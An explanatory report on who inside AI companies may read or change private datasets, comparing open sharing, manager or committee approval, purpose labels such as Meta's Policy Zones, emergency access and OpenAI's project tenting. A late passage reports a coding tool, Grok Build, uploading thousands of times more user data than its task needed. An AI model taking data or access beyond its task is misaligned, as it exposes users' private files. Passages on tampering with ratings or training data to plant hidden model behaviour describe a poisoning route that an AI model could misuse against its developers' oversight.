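# Access to private datasets inside AI organisations: open sharing and authorisation workflows

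## What private datasets do AI organisations hold, and who inside wants access?

AI organisations train their models on large collections of data and test them on others. Anyone can download some of this material, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Much of the rest stays inside the organisation, including people's conversations with chatbots, archives from publishers, the scores that paid reviewers give to a model's replies, and the tests used on a new model before release. A private dataset is one that an organisation holds but does not publish, whether it collected, bought, licensed or generated the data.

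An organisation that keeps a dataset private must still decide which of its staff may use it. Under open internal sharing, staff can use the dataset by default. An authorisation workflow instead requires each person to apply, state a purpose and wait for approval. Open sharing is quick and lets researchers discover unplanned uses for the data, but it also exposes the data to every colleague who is careless, nosy or about to leave for a competitor. Authorisation limits how many such people have access, but it delays applicants and creates work for reviewers.

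Outsiders know the contents of these datasets only in outline. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific training dataset in its first filing. The European Union's AI Act requires a longer form, with a space for listing private third-party datasets that are already publicly known. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has "N/A" in that space, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has "Not applicable". Companies have a commercial reason to disclose little. PYMNTS reported that they treat the choice and make-up of training data as core intellectual capital and fear that a detailed account would let rivals infer how they train. The European form also covers only training data, so it leaves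 out test sets and safety testing records.

### The main kinds

More staff probably want access to user conversations than to any other private dataset. Training teams want them because they show what people ask and where the model answers badly. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT chats and on sessions with Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions from people who allow it or who send feedback, and may add data from its employees' use of internal-only models.

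*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, partly to make it flatter users less. The contractors see no usernames. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they do see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes shows where the person may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details, but acknowledges on its page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers, so chats without names can still identify people.

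Safety staff also read conversations, in their case to investigate the ones that automatic classifiers have flagged. Anthropic may also use flagged chats for safety research, according to its consumer help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

The people who want access to licensed and purchased text are mostly the engineers who clean, filter and mix it for a model's first and longest stage of training, and the lawyers who check each use against the contract. OpenAI describes partnerships that may give it access to unpublished archives and their metadata. Anthropic reports having commercial licences for text and images, private datasets from other third parties, and physical texts it has acquired.

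Developers later use human ratings and written demonstrations to refine a model's behaviour. A rater compares two replies and marks the better one, or writes a good reply for the model to imitate. The researchers who run this stage turn the ratings into a reward, and the model learns to produce replies that earn it. They need the individual judgements as well as the averages, because a batch of odd ratings may come from one confused rater or a badly worded instruction.

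A training task is a problem with a way of scoring the answer, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Good tasks are expensive. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work, and it also generates examples with its own models, including unreleased ones. Researchers training the next model want access to these tasks, as do engineers who look for flaws in the scoring.

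Held-out test sets are questions that developers keep out of training so that they can measure what a model has learned. Evaluation teams run them, and training teams would like to see them too, because failed questions show what to fix. But a model that has trained on the questions may recite the answers, which would invalidate the score. This can happen by accident if someone copies a test set into a folder of training data.

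Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The test records contain the prompts, the model's answers, the experts' grades and sometimes the methods that got past the safeguards. Safety researchers need the full text to compare one model with the next and to fix the safeguards. Managers deciding whether to release a model can usually work from the results alone.

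Customers' data is the material that businesses, schools and software developers send through a model for their own work. Most researchers are not entitled to access it. OpenAI tells its business customers that they own their inputs and outputs and that it does not train on them by default. Support engineers and abuse investigators sometimes need to see customers' data, but even then contracts limit who can receive it. In its terms for school customers, Anthropic classes customer content as confidential information, which it may share only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it and have accepted a duty of confidentiality.

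The harms depend on the kind of data and on whether the wrong person reads or alters it.

| Private dataset | Harm if the wrong person reads or copies it | Harm if someone changes it |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations | Exposes illness, debts or family quarrels, sometimes of a person the reader can identify | Gives training teams a false picture of users and spoils evidence of abuse |
| Licensed or purchased text | Breaks the contract and hands a rival material that the organisation paid for | Plants falsehoods or hidden behaviour in the model |
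| Ratings and demonstrations | Shows a rival which behaviour the organisation rewards | Teaches the model to prefer worse replies |
| Training tasks | Lets a rival train on costly work for nothing | Rewards the model for wrong answers or for cheating |
| Held-out test sets | Lets the questions leak into training, so that scores rise without any gain in ability | Makes a model look stronger or weaker than it is |
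| Dangerous-capability records | Gives an attacker instructions or a list of weak safeguards | Lets a dangerous model pass as a safe one |
| Customers' data | Reveals trade secrets and breaches a contract | Corrupts the customer's work or the record of it |

### Reading and changing

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which is protection against unauthorised reading, from integrity, which is protection against unauthorised changes or deletion. Read access and write access (permission to change or delete data) need separate treatment because a dataset may need one kind of protection far more than the other. Every employee could read an AI company's copy of Common Crawl without harm, since it contains no secrets, but very few should be able to edit it. A temporary extract of user conversations that an analyst makes for a single count needs confidentiality more than integrity.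 The analyst can make another if someone damages it, but a leak would be as bad as a leak of the original data.

Integrity matters more for AI than for most uses of data. A model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Someone with write access to the ratings can therefore alter a model's behaviour without needing access to the model.

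Protecting data from tampering also takes different measures from keeping it secret. NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that no longer match if the file changes. They also recommend that whoever revises data sign the revision digitally, including revisions to the human feedback used in training. Neither measure stops anyone from reading the data. A strict list of approved readers, in turn, doesn't prevent tampering by someone on the list who also has write access. Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of defences for AI systems, makes the same distinction. It calls for developers to minimise internal access to models and datasets as a defence against both tampering and model theft, and to protect integrity verifiably as a defence against tampering alone.

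The word "open" does not fully describe an access regime, because an organisation can let every researcher read the training tasks but allow only three people to change them.

### Insiders, owners and the minimum of access

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, including employees, contractors and embedded partners. A contractor who rates ChatGPT conversations from home is an insider at OpenAI, even if another company pays them.

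The data owner is the person or team that decides who may use a dataset and answers for its protection. The role corresponds to what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the *information owner*, an official with authority over specified information and responsibility for the controls on it from creation to disposal. For a held-out test set, the data owner might be the head of the evaluation team, who decides which colleagues may open it and is accountable if the questions turn up in training data. The data owner need not be the legal owner. A business customer owns the documents it sends to OpenAI, but someone inside OpenAI must still decide which engineers can open them.

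Data owners who restrict access usually cite least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access their current task needs. NIST's definition of *least privilege* covers both users and programs acting on their behalf. For example, a researcher who wants to know how many conversations concern cooking needs only a count, which a system can produce without showing her any chats. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for questions like this. It groups conversations into general patterns, suppresses groups that are too small, and gives employees no access to the raw text.

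Least privilege is harder to apply to exploratory work, because a researcher can't tell the minimum access she needs until she has looked at the data. For example, if she suspects that a model gives worse advice to anxious people, she can't say in advance which conversations would show it, and a count of conversations will not help her much.

Over-entitlement, where people hold more access than their work requires, builds up when nobody enforces least privilege. *Least Privilege* (2025), a standard from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), traces it to job changes, in which organisations often grant privileges and never revoke them. For example, an investigator who reviewed flagged chats might move to the billing team and still be able to open those chats two years later. Even if she never does, a thief who steals her password could. NCSC-NZ warns that excess privileges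 increase the damage from any compromised account. The minimum level it expects of government agencies includes a formal process for granting, reviewing and removing access.

### From open sharing to authorisation

By the standard of least privilege, open internal sharing is deliberate over-entitlement. The organisation lets most people reach more data than they need because working out each person's needs would take too much effort or stifle research. An organisation with a full authorisation workflow accepts that effort and the risk to research in order to limit access. Several regimes fall between these two, and AI companies' published rules illustrate most of them.

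The mildest restriction allows only a particular team to use a dataset. When consumers let Anthropic train on their chats, Anthropic separates the chats from user IDs and limits access to "a small number of personnel involved in model training". Under a rule like this, access depends on a person's team, and they don't have to state a purpose.

An organisation can require staff to take a course in handling data before giving them access to it. The evidence that any AI company does this is weak. Cape, a company with a commercial interest in privacy, writes on its blog that authorised OpenAI staff must complete special training before they can see user content, and that OpenAI documents each access. Such training reduces mistakes but does little to stop someone who intends harm.

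Access with logging lets people open the data without asking first and keeps a record of what they opened. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a version for eligible business customers who request it. Anthropic staff may view these customers' content only under a published reason code. Two codes apply to viewing, one for safety investigations and one for incidents that affect the customer. Each manual view creates an entry that the customer receives within two business days. The entry gives the employee's department and reason but not their name. Automated processing is not logged as a view, and the scheme does not cover consumer plans. Anthropic says the feature records access and neither grants nor restricts it, so it works by deterring staff who know that the customer will see the entry. Because staff need one of the permitted reasons, the scheme is also partway towards access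 that requires a stated purpose.

Under manager approval, employees need a manager's permission before they can see the data. Microsoft uses this arrangement when its employees review prompts that its systems have flagged as possible abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts. A reviewer works from a secured computer and gets "just-in-time" approval from a team manager, which means permission given when it is needed rather than standing access. A manager knows which cases the team is working on and can answer quickly, but also wants those cases finished and has little reason to doubt a familiar colleague.

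Committee approval brings in people who do not share that interest. Several reviewers, some from outside the applicant's team, weigh the stated purpose against the sensitivity of the data. Repositories of human genetic data commonly work this way. Committee approval is the slowest regime and depends most on what the applicant chose to write.

A single conversation can fall under more than one of these sets of access rules. Anthropic says that, by default, its employees cannot open a consumer's chats. If the user has agreed to model training, a small team can access the text without seeing the user's ID. If a chat needs review for a possible breach of the usage policy, designated members of the Trust & Safety team may read it on a need-to-know basis, whether or not the user agreed to training.

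## How do open sharing and authorisation workflows operate?

Suppose that Nadia, a researcher at an AI company, suspects that its chatbot gives worse advice to anxious people and wants to read 5,000 user conversations to find out. She could start within the hour under open internal sharing, but an authorisation workflow would require several colleagues to make decisions first. Most of the evidence on how such requests go wrong comes from hospitals, where auditors and researchers have studied who opens patient records. AI companies have published little similar evidence.

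### Open sharing

Nadia first has to find the data. A searchable catalogue lists the company's datasets and gives each one's description, columns, data owner and sensitivity. Without a catalogue, permission to read everything would be of little use to her, because she wouldn't know which tables exist. A catalogue can also be more open than the data it describes. *Orchestrating differential data access for translational research* describes a biomedical pilot that linked a catalogue of research cohorts and human samples to an application system, so scientists could see what existed before applying for it.

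Nadia can open the table because the company added her account to a "research" group when she joined, and that group can read conversations by default. Nobody decided whether Nadia herself should have access. Access depends on who belongs to the group, which may include interns, contractors and automated programs that nobody considered when setting the permission.

In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020), Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google make a good case for this kind of openness with source code. They argue that broad access lets engineers learn by following their curiosity and fix faults outside their own jobs, and makes it harder for anyone to write inappropriate code unnoticed. Some of this carries over to data, since more people reading a table means more people who might spot an error in it.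 But unlike source code, data can include people's medical concerns, and the chapter recommends strict limits on access to sensitive data.

The system logs each time Nadia opens the table. An auditor can assess what she did if the entry lists her search terms and the 5,000 conversations she opened, but not if it shows only that she started a session on the data warehouse, since she could have done almost anything in that session. Barrett and colleagues recommend tools that each do one thing, because these leave a readable record.

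Logging can also discourage legitimate work. Økland and colleagues (2011) asked Norwegian health workers whether the thought of the log had ever stopped them from reading confidential information that they ought to have read for their work. According to Hystad's (2014) master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that it had.

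The last part of the open regime is the audit, a later check of who used which data and whether the use fitted its purpose. At Google, teammates review one another's unusual access, because they know the job well enough to notice a colleague who keeps opening something they don't need. But a central team looks for intruders, whose actions may seem harmless until someone compares several teams' logs.

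Open sharing relies heavily on audits because little else prevents employees from looking at data out of curiosity. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014), a report by Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen), covers four hospital trusts that gave staff broad access to patient records. Staff at Oslo University Hospital looked up records more than 100 million times a year. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital carried out about ten a year. All four trusts acknowledged that their checks were unsuited to finding snooping. The auditors concluded that whether a trust discovered any snooping would be almost a matter of chance.

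Software can help managers choose which look-ups to review. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that Hystad describes, a program scored about 7.3 million look-ups by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. A large academic medical centre used a simpler test, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*. In seven months of 2018, its monitoring system flagged 444 staff for opening the record of a patient they were not treating. Denmark also involves patients in checking access. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* reports that citizens receive a letter when a doctor who has no treatment relationship with them opens their record. These letters resemble the notices that Anthropic sends to some business customers.

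These methods work because a hospital has a list of who is treating whom. There is no such list for Nadia, whose job is to read strangers' conversations, so on most days her log would look much like a snoop's. An auditor could still spot a search for a particular person's name, or a bulk download by someone who has just resigned, but would miss much of the idle reading.

### The authorisation workflow

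At a company with an authorisation workflow, someone classifies the dataset before Nadia applies for access. A security or privacy team usually defines the classes, and the team that collected the data picks one. In Barrett and colleagues' three-class example, anyone in the company can read "public" data, only groups with a business purpose can read "sensitive" data, and nobody has permanent access to "highly sensitive" data. They rate the risk of write access separately. User conversations would probably fall into the strictest class.

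Classification often fails because it isn't applied to copies of the original. At the University Hospital of North Norway, staff routinely scanned sensitive documents and stored them as images. Riksrevisjonen found that every employee of the trust could open those images, including employees who had no right to open the records the images belonged to. An AI company would have the same problem if Nadia saved her sample to a shared folder.

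The company also has to name a data owner to decide on requests. Norwegian rules required each patient record to show who was responsible for it, but none of the four trusts complied, and staff generally didn't know what the role involved. In North Norway, the written procedure made this unnamed person responsible for ordering a log check when someone suspected snooping. If the owner of Nadia's dataset has changed jobs, her request may go unread, or be sent to a default approver who knows nothing about the data.

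Nadia now files the request. A specialist interviewed for *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space*, a paper on the European Union's scheme for reusing health records, said a permit should specify what the person may do, with which data, at what level of detail, for how long and from which computing environment. Nadia might ask to read 5,000 conversations from March, without usernames, for 30 days, in a workspace that blocks downloads.

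A slow or awkward form can lead people to ask for more than they need, to avoid waiting for a second request, or to bypass the form altogether. Staff at two of the four Norwegian trusts had borrowed each other's logins. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes Swedish hospital staff who stuck passwords above their computers and wrote one on the wall of a consulting room. Shared logins also make the audit unreliable, because the log records the wrong person's name.

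Applicants state their purpose on the form. Barrett and colleagues prefer a reference that software can check, such as a ticket or case number, over a free-text explanation. When a support agent opens a customer's payment details, for example, the system can confirm that the case number belongs to that customer. The Norwegian trusts' systems had no such check. They offered preset reasons that fitted the work badly, and users could instead enter any word or even a single character.

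The ticket model suits research less well than it suits customer support. Nadia can give the number of an approved project, and the system can confirm that the project exists and that she works on it. But it can't confirm that she needs these conversations for the project or will use them only for that purpose, so someone has to read her explanation and judge it.

At the review stage, the data owner can approve the request, refuse it or narrow it, perhaps by offering 500 conversations first. For the most sensitive data, the company may also require a second person's approval, which Google calls *multi-party authorization*. This catches honest mistakes and forces a thief to corrupt or deceive a second person. It works best on narrow requests, because an approver can understand "let Nadia read these 5,000 conversations" much better than "add Nadia to the group with production access".

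Some companies also require the applicant to confirm a risky request on a separate, well-protected phone. This stops an intruder who has taken over many of the company's computers, but not a dishonest employee, who will confirm their own request.

Reviews often fail because approvers act out of habit or deference. An approver who has said yes to forty similar requests may not read the next one closely. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may be reluctant to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. They warn that the system has little value unless people can say no. Riksrevisjonen found a similar weakness in Norway, where managers gave out standard sets of permissions with little thought for what each person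 needed.

If the owner refuses, Nadia will want to know why. A detailed explanation helps an honest applicant correct the request, but a dishonest one can use it to word the next attempt. Google's engineers suggest matching the detail to the access a person already holds. Someone with very little access gets only a refusal. Others get a code to take to the support team, and the most trusted also get advice on how to fix the problem themselves.

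Once the owner approves, an administrator or a program has to change the access settings, and the new settings may grant more access than the owner approved. In North Norway, an employee could open an otherwise closed record by giving a reason, but this also opened it to other staff, across both physical and mental health departments, for 24 hours. An AI company makes the same mistake if it can grant access only to whole teams, because approving Nadia's request then lets in everyone on her team.

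The grant should have an expiry date that the owner sets and the system enforces. Temporary access is especially useful where a system can't precisely control which data someone sees, because it still limits when they can see it. A company can tie temporary access to a schedule, such as a week on call, or give it on request. It can also require two-person approval.

Access that never expires is a common reason people have more access than they need. At the Norwegian trusts, people who left lost access when their salary stopped. But none of the trusts had a routine for people who changed jobs internally, and some employees held access they didn't know about. *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation*, on a shared login for European life scientists, requires access to end when a person's employer or status changes. Choosing how long access should last is partly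 guesswork. After a patient's discharge, staff could normally open the record for another 14 days in Oslo and 60 in Bergen.

During Nadia's 30 days, the system logs her use, as it would under open sharing. Under authorisation, an auditor can also compare the log with her approved request. Searches for "panic attack" fit her stated purpose, but a search for her former boyfriend does not. The request helps only if someone makes this comparison. Her access ends on the thirtieth day unless she asks to renew it and the owner approves. Renewal becomes a formality if the owner can't see how she used the data. Revoking her access closes the original table to her but doesn't remove any copies she has made.

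### Rules by role, attribute and purpose

Software can make many of these decisions without a human reviewer, by applying rules.

The simplest rules depend on role. For example, a rule might let every safety researcher, but nobody in sales, read flagged conversations. RAND, an American research institute, includes role-based access among its baseline controls for AI systems, both for reading data and for starting or changing a training run. Roles are easy to understand and check, but they are crude, because two safety researchers may work on projects that need entirely different data.

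Attribute-based rules consider more facts. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines the method for NIST. The system checks attributes of the person, the data, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. A policy might let permanent employees who have passed a privacy course read conversations, provided that the users agreed to research and the employee is on a company laptop. If Nadia moves to the billing team, a rule based on team membership will end her access without anyone having to revoke it. But this depends on accurate records. If the staff directory takes a month to show her move, she keeps her access for that month.

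Norwegian hospitals have tried to tie access to the task as well. *Fact sheet 14*, a guide for the country's health sector, describes decision-based access control, in which a doctor can open a patient's record only if there is a decision to treat that patient. The doctor's role still limits which kinds of decision count. An AI company could do something similar for abuse investigations by opening a flagged conversation only to the investigator assigned to the case.

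Purpose rules restrict what people may do with data after they have opened it. A company might allow message delivery times to be used to detect spam but not for advertising. An ordinary access list can't enforce this for long because it only controls who can open a particular table. When an engineer writes results from that table into a new one, the new table has its own list, which may include people who never had permission to see the source.

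### Policy Zones, a system of purpose rules

In July 2025, Meta described Policy Zones, a system it built to limit the purposes for which data can be used. Meta had previously relied on access lists, which required it to store data for each purpose separately and audit many individual datasets. This became unmanageable as the company grew. Policy Zones instead attaches a label that must follow the data, and anything made from labelled data must be at least as restricted as its source.

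Meta's worked example uses information about messages, such as when they were delivered, and not their text. It runs as follows.

1. An engineer attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA to the program that records this information. A central configuration lists the purposes for which people may use data with that label.
2. The data passes through a queue into Meta's data warehouse, and Policy Zones checks that the label goes with it.
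3. Another engineer writes a query to count the messages each user sends per day and save the counts in a new table. Before the query runs, a program works out which tables it reads, how it changes the data and where the results will go.
4. A policy service checks that the label permits the engineer's purpose and that the new table carries the label too.
5. If both checks succeed, the policy service issues a signed digital token. The warehouse's own permission system checks the token before it releases any data. If either check fails, the query is blocked, and a debugging tool suggests a repair, such as adding the missing label.

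Under the same rules, a machine learning job that reads data labelled with restrictions takes on the label and passes it to its temporary files and the finished model. A spam filter trained on messaging data therefore remains subject to the restrictions on that data. An ordinary access list wouldn't extend those restrictions to the model, because the model doesn't look like a copy of the table it was trained on.

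Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows each day, from hundreds of thousands of distinct queries. Meta says the system also checks trillions of times per hour whether users have consented to a particular use. A very large company can therefore run purpose rules across its data warehouse, but Meta does not report how many improper uses the system stops or misses.

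Labels tend to spread too far, a problem known as label creep. If a query accidentally reads a restricted table, everything made from its output inherits the restriction. Engineers can remove a label through reclassification, but only under rules specific to that label. For example, they may have to add statistical noise that hides individual users or have a human expert review the case. Adding a label to an existing dataset can break programs that depend on it, so Meta simulates the effects first. Meta also abandoned an earlier, more expressive set of rules because engineers struggled to understand why it had blocked them.

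Policy Zones tracks data most easily through SQL, the standard language for database queries. For some processing in other languages, Meta still relies on keeping the data separate.

Where the labels work, Meta's engineers may not need to request access to a restricted area, because the system limits what they can do with the data. A company could use rules like these to approve fewer requests by hand without opening its data to every use. The rules could keep Nadia's sample out of an advertising model, but they would not stop her from reading a neighbour's conversation out of curiosity, because she has permission to read the conversations.

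### Emergency access

If a user appears to be planning an attack, an investigator may need to read the conversation before the data owner can approve access. Many systems therefore allow escalation, in which people give themselves extra access without prior approval, knowing that its use may be audited. The most common form is emergency access, which engineers call "breaking the glass", after fire alarms.

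*From Legislation to Practice* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes an override that Hospital S. João in Portugal introduced for reports containing genetic information. Eleven doctors could open the reports normally. Anyone else saw a warning and could turn back, or give a reason and continue. Each week the system emailed a summary to the person's superior. Over 15 weeks in 2009, users outside the authorised group tried to open a report 385 times and went ahead 208 times (54%). Half of those who went ahead chose the ready-made reason that they needed the information urgently, and 18% said that they ought to belong to the authorised group.

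The warning evidently deterred people, although some of the 385 attempts may have been repeats by doctors who mistook it for a software fault. The study's comparison with the previous year is less convincing. Farinha and colleagues report that access by unauthorised users fell from 17% to 11% of the number of genetic reports. But the number of reports had tripled, and the later figure appears to include attempts that stopped at the warning. The number of unauthorised people who tried to gain access rose from 72 to 130.

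In Norway, hospital staff used exceptions to access rules so often that they became routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined one hospital's logs and found exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was too large, and the reasons recorded in it too vague, for anyone to audit it for misuse. Rostad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway that had separate mechanisms for emergencies and for ordinary cases the rules did not cover. According to Hystad, staff used the ordinary exception 54,096 times in a month, or 17% of all record views, and emergency access 67 times.

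The gap between those two numbers suggests that the main problem was that the normal rules didn't match how patients move between departments. Staff met the obstacle so often that many stopped thinking about it. Engum (2008), cited by Hystad, found that a third of the heaviest users at another Norwegian hospital didn't consciously choose the reason they selected. Rostad and Edsberg thought the better explanations in the log could show which needs the normal rules should cover. Barrett and colleagues similarly write that repeated emergency access for one task at Google is often a sign that the task needs a proper, safer route.

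Hospitals have a stronger reason than AI companies to let people override access rules. A doctor without a patient's record may give the wrong drug, so hospital systems grant access when in doubt, whereas most safety-critical systems refuse it. Nadia's study can wait until Monday, so an AI company could limit emergency access to the few people who handle urgent threats and system failures, and exclude researchers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that any mechanism for bypassing access controls be limited to a similarly small group, generally just the engineers who keep services running. They also advise companies to monitor every use closely and to test the mechanism regularly so that it works when needed. At Google, teams usually review their own members' emergency access. A team might go through the past week's uses at its weekly meeting, and anyone who used emergency access without a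 good reason would have to explain it to colleagues who know the job.

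## How do AI organisations of different sizes handle access now?

AI companies publish some rules about who may read customers' conversations, but very little about who may read ratings, test sets or safety-testing records. Most of what outsiders know about access to research data comes from leaks, anonymous staff and companies' accounts of security failures. This evidence probably makes practice look worse than it is, because reporters seldom write about a company whose access rules work.

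Small firms hardly appear in the available evidence. The closest example to a small firm is Cursor, a coding startup that SpaceX bought for $60 billion. A ten-person laboratory probably keeps its data in one shared account that everyone can open, because nobody has had a reason to set up anything else, but this is a guess.

### What companies promise their customers

The published rules on conversations all restrict access. Anthropic's limit it by team, and Microsoft's require a manager's approval. Companies don't always volunteer the details. For example, the description of contractors reading ChatGPT conversations came from reporters.

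Customers can learn from these rules which groups may look at their data, but not how many people belong to those groups, how often the company refuses a request or how often audits find improper access. Anthropic's "small number of personnel" in model training could be ten people or two hundred. The notices Anthropic sends some business customers are more useful, because those customers learn of each manual view.

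Companies have good reason to publish rules on who can read customer conversations before they publish rules for other data, because customers ask about their own data, and contracts and privacy laws create duties towards them. No customer has a similar claim on a held-out test set, so a company can change who reads it without telling anyone outside the company.

Access rules matter more when a company keeps data for longer. Several of Anthropic's business customers had agreements that it would retain none of their data. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping those models' user data for 30 days to support its safety work, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). For those 30 days, the customers now depend on Anthropic's rules about which employees may open their data.

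The Axios story was mainly about Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceX's AI unit. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of a user's data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as it needed. The company deleted the data, but it remained unclear how long it had stored the files, whether anyone had accessed them and how customers could verify the deletion. A good access log would show whether an employee had opened the files, so either the company had no such log or it had not published its contents. Uploading only the 192 kilobytes would have protected the user better than any approval process, because employees can't misuse files the company never collected.

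### Scale AI's public links

Developers also send private datasets to suppliers, whose access rules may be much looser than their own. Scale AI hires contractors to prepare and grade training material for AI developers. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had been managing this work in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, according to Ticong's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025).

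At least seven of the documents were confidential manuals for work on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They described its weaknesses, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Scale had tried to hide the client's identity on some projects but had left Google's branding on some of the files. Meta's material included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive it should sound. The xAI documents described at least ten projects, including Project Xylophone, which contained 700 prompts for improving conversation on a wide range of topics. A competitor could have learned from this material where a model was weak and what its developer was paying to improve.

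Scale also exposed its own workers' data. Spreadsheets listed thousands of contractors' personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others recorded pay disputes and named people Scale had banned by mistake.

Public links are efficient for a workforce like this because contractors join, switch projects and leave, and a coordinator can send them all the same link without maintaining a list of accounts. A new contractor can start reading at once from a personal email account. But the link also works for a contractor who left last month, or for a stranger who gets it from one. Readers don't have to sign in, so the company can't reliably find out later who they were. Contractors themselves called the arrangement "incredibly janky". Open internal sharing is stricter, because it limits access to insiders and can log what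 each one opens.

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. A competitor or another outsider could have rewritten a manual so that contractors rewarded the wrong answers, and the client might then have trained a model on the results. Ticong reports no case of this. Making the manuals read-only would have removed most of this risk without slowing contractors who only needed to read them.

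Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled every user's ability to share documents publicly from its systems. A blanket change like this stops further leaks quickly, but it can cut off contractors who reached their instructions only through a public link, until someone adds them by name. A company that has relied on links may have no list of who needs which document and have to compile one while people wait to work.

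It's hard to tell whether Scale lost any clients because of the leak. Ticong cites a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, which neither company had confirmed. But Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale, which gave Meta's competitors a separate reason to leave. OpenAI's departure can't have been a reaction to the leak, because Metz reported it in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) days before the documents came to light. OpenAI said it had been winding the work down even before Meta's investment.

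### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI restricted access to some projects so tightly that staff complained they could hardly work. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company was using "information tenting", a form of compartmentalisation in which only named people may see or discuss each project. Only people formally admitted to a project, or "read into" it, can see its code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

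OpenAI's rules covered conversation as well as files. While the company was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only people cleared for the project could talk about it in shared parts of the office.

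Tenting can therefore hide more than an authorisation workflow does. With a catalogue and an application form, Nadia can find a dataset and request it. If the dataset is inside a tent, she may never hear of it and might spend a month building a worse version. This wasted work is hard to measure because there is no refused request on record.

One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". This is a predictable result of granting access by project. Suppose Nadia needs one set of test results from the o1 team. If OpenAI can only grant access to the whole project, it must either refuse her reasonable request, which holds up her work, or let her see far more than she needs, which breaks the rule of least privilege.

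The same person said that OpenAI later improved this by reading more people into the particular things they needed, "without being read in on others". Smaller grants of access fit the work better but require many more decisions. All of this comes from unnamed people speaking to one newspaper. Outsiders don't know how many tents OpenAI has, who admits people to them or whether admission expires.

OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024, and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and DeepSeek had not responded. Tents are a poor defence against distillation, because an outsider can collect a model's answers through an ordinary user account.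 They are more useful against a spy on the staff or an employee who is about to join a competitor. Some of OpenAI's other measures weren't aimed at datasets. For example, to protect its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), it kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

Newer reporting describes much looser controls. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had begun raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The staff argued that controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports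 that the concerns covered access to code, research documents and internal tools. It also reports that the company disputes the criticism and says it keeps sensitive systems protected.

Both accounts may be right. The earliest warnings came well before the work on o1, so OpenAI may have gone from loose to very tight access within a couple of years. Or it may have strictly limited access to a few important projects and left other material widely available. We can't tell which from anonymous accounts, and the people most willing to talk to a reporter may be those who lost an argument inside the company.

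OpenAI appears to enforce its rules. In October 2026 it parted ways with three researchers who it said had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The case is only weak evidence about data access, because "sensitive information" could mean research plans or code as easily as a dataset. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. File permissions don't protect against recording devices, although tenting limits how many people can discuss a project in the room.

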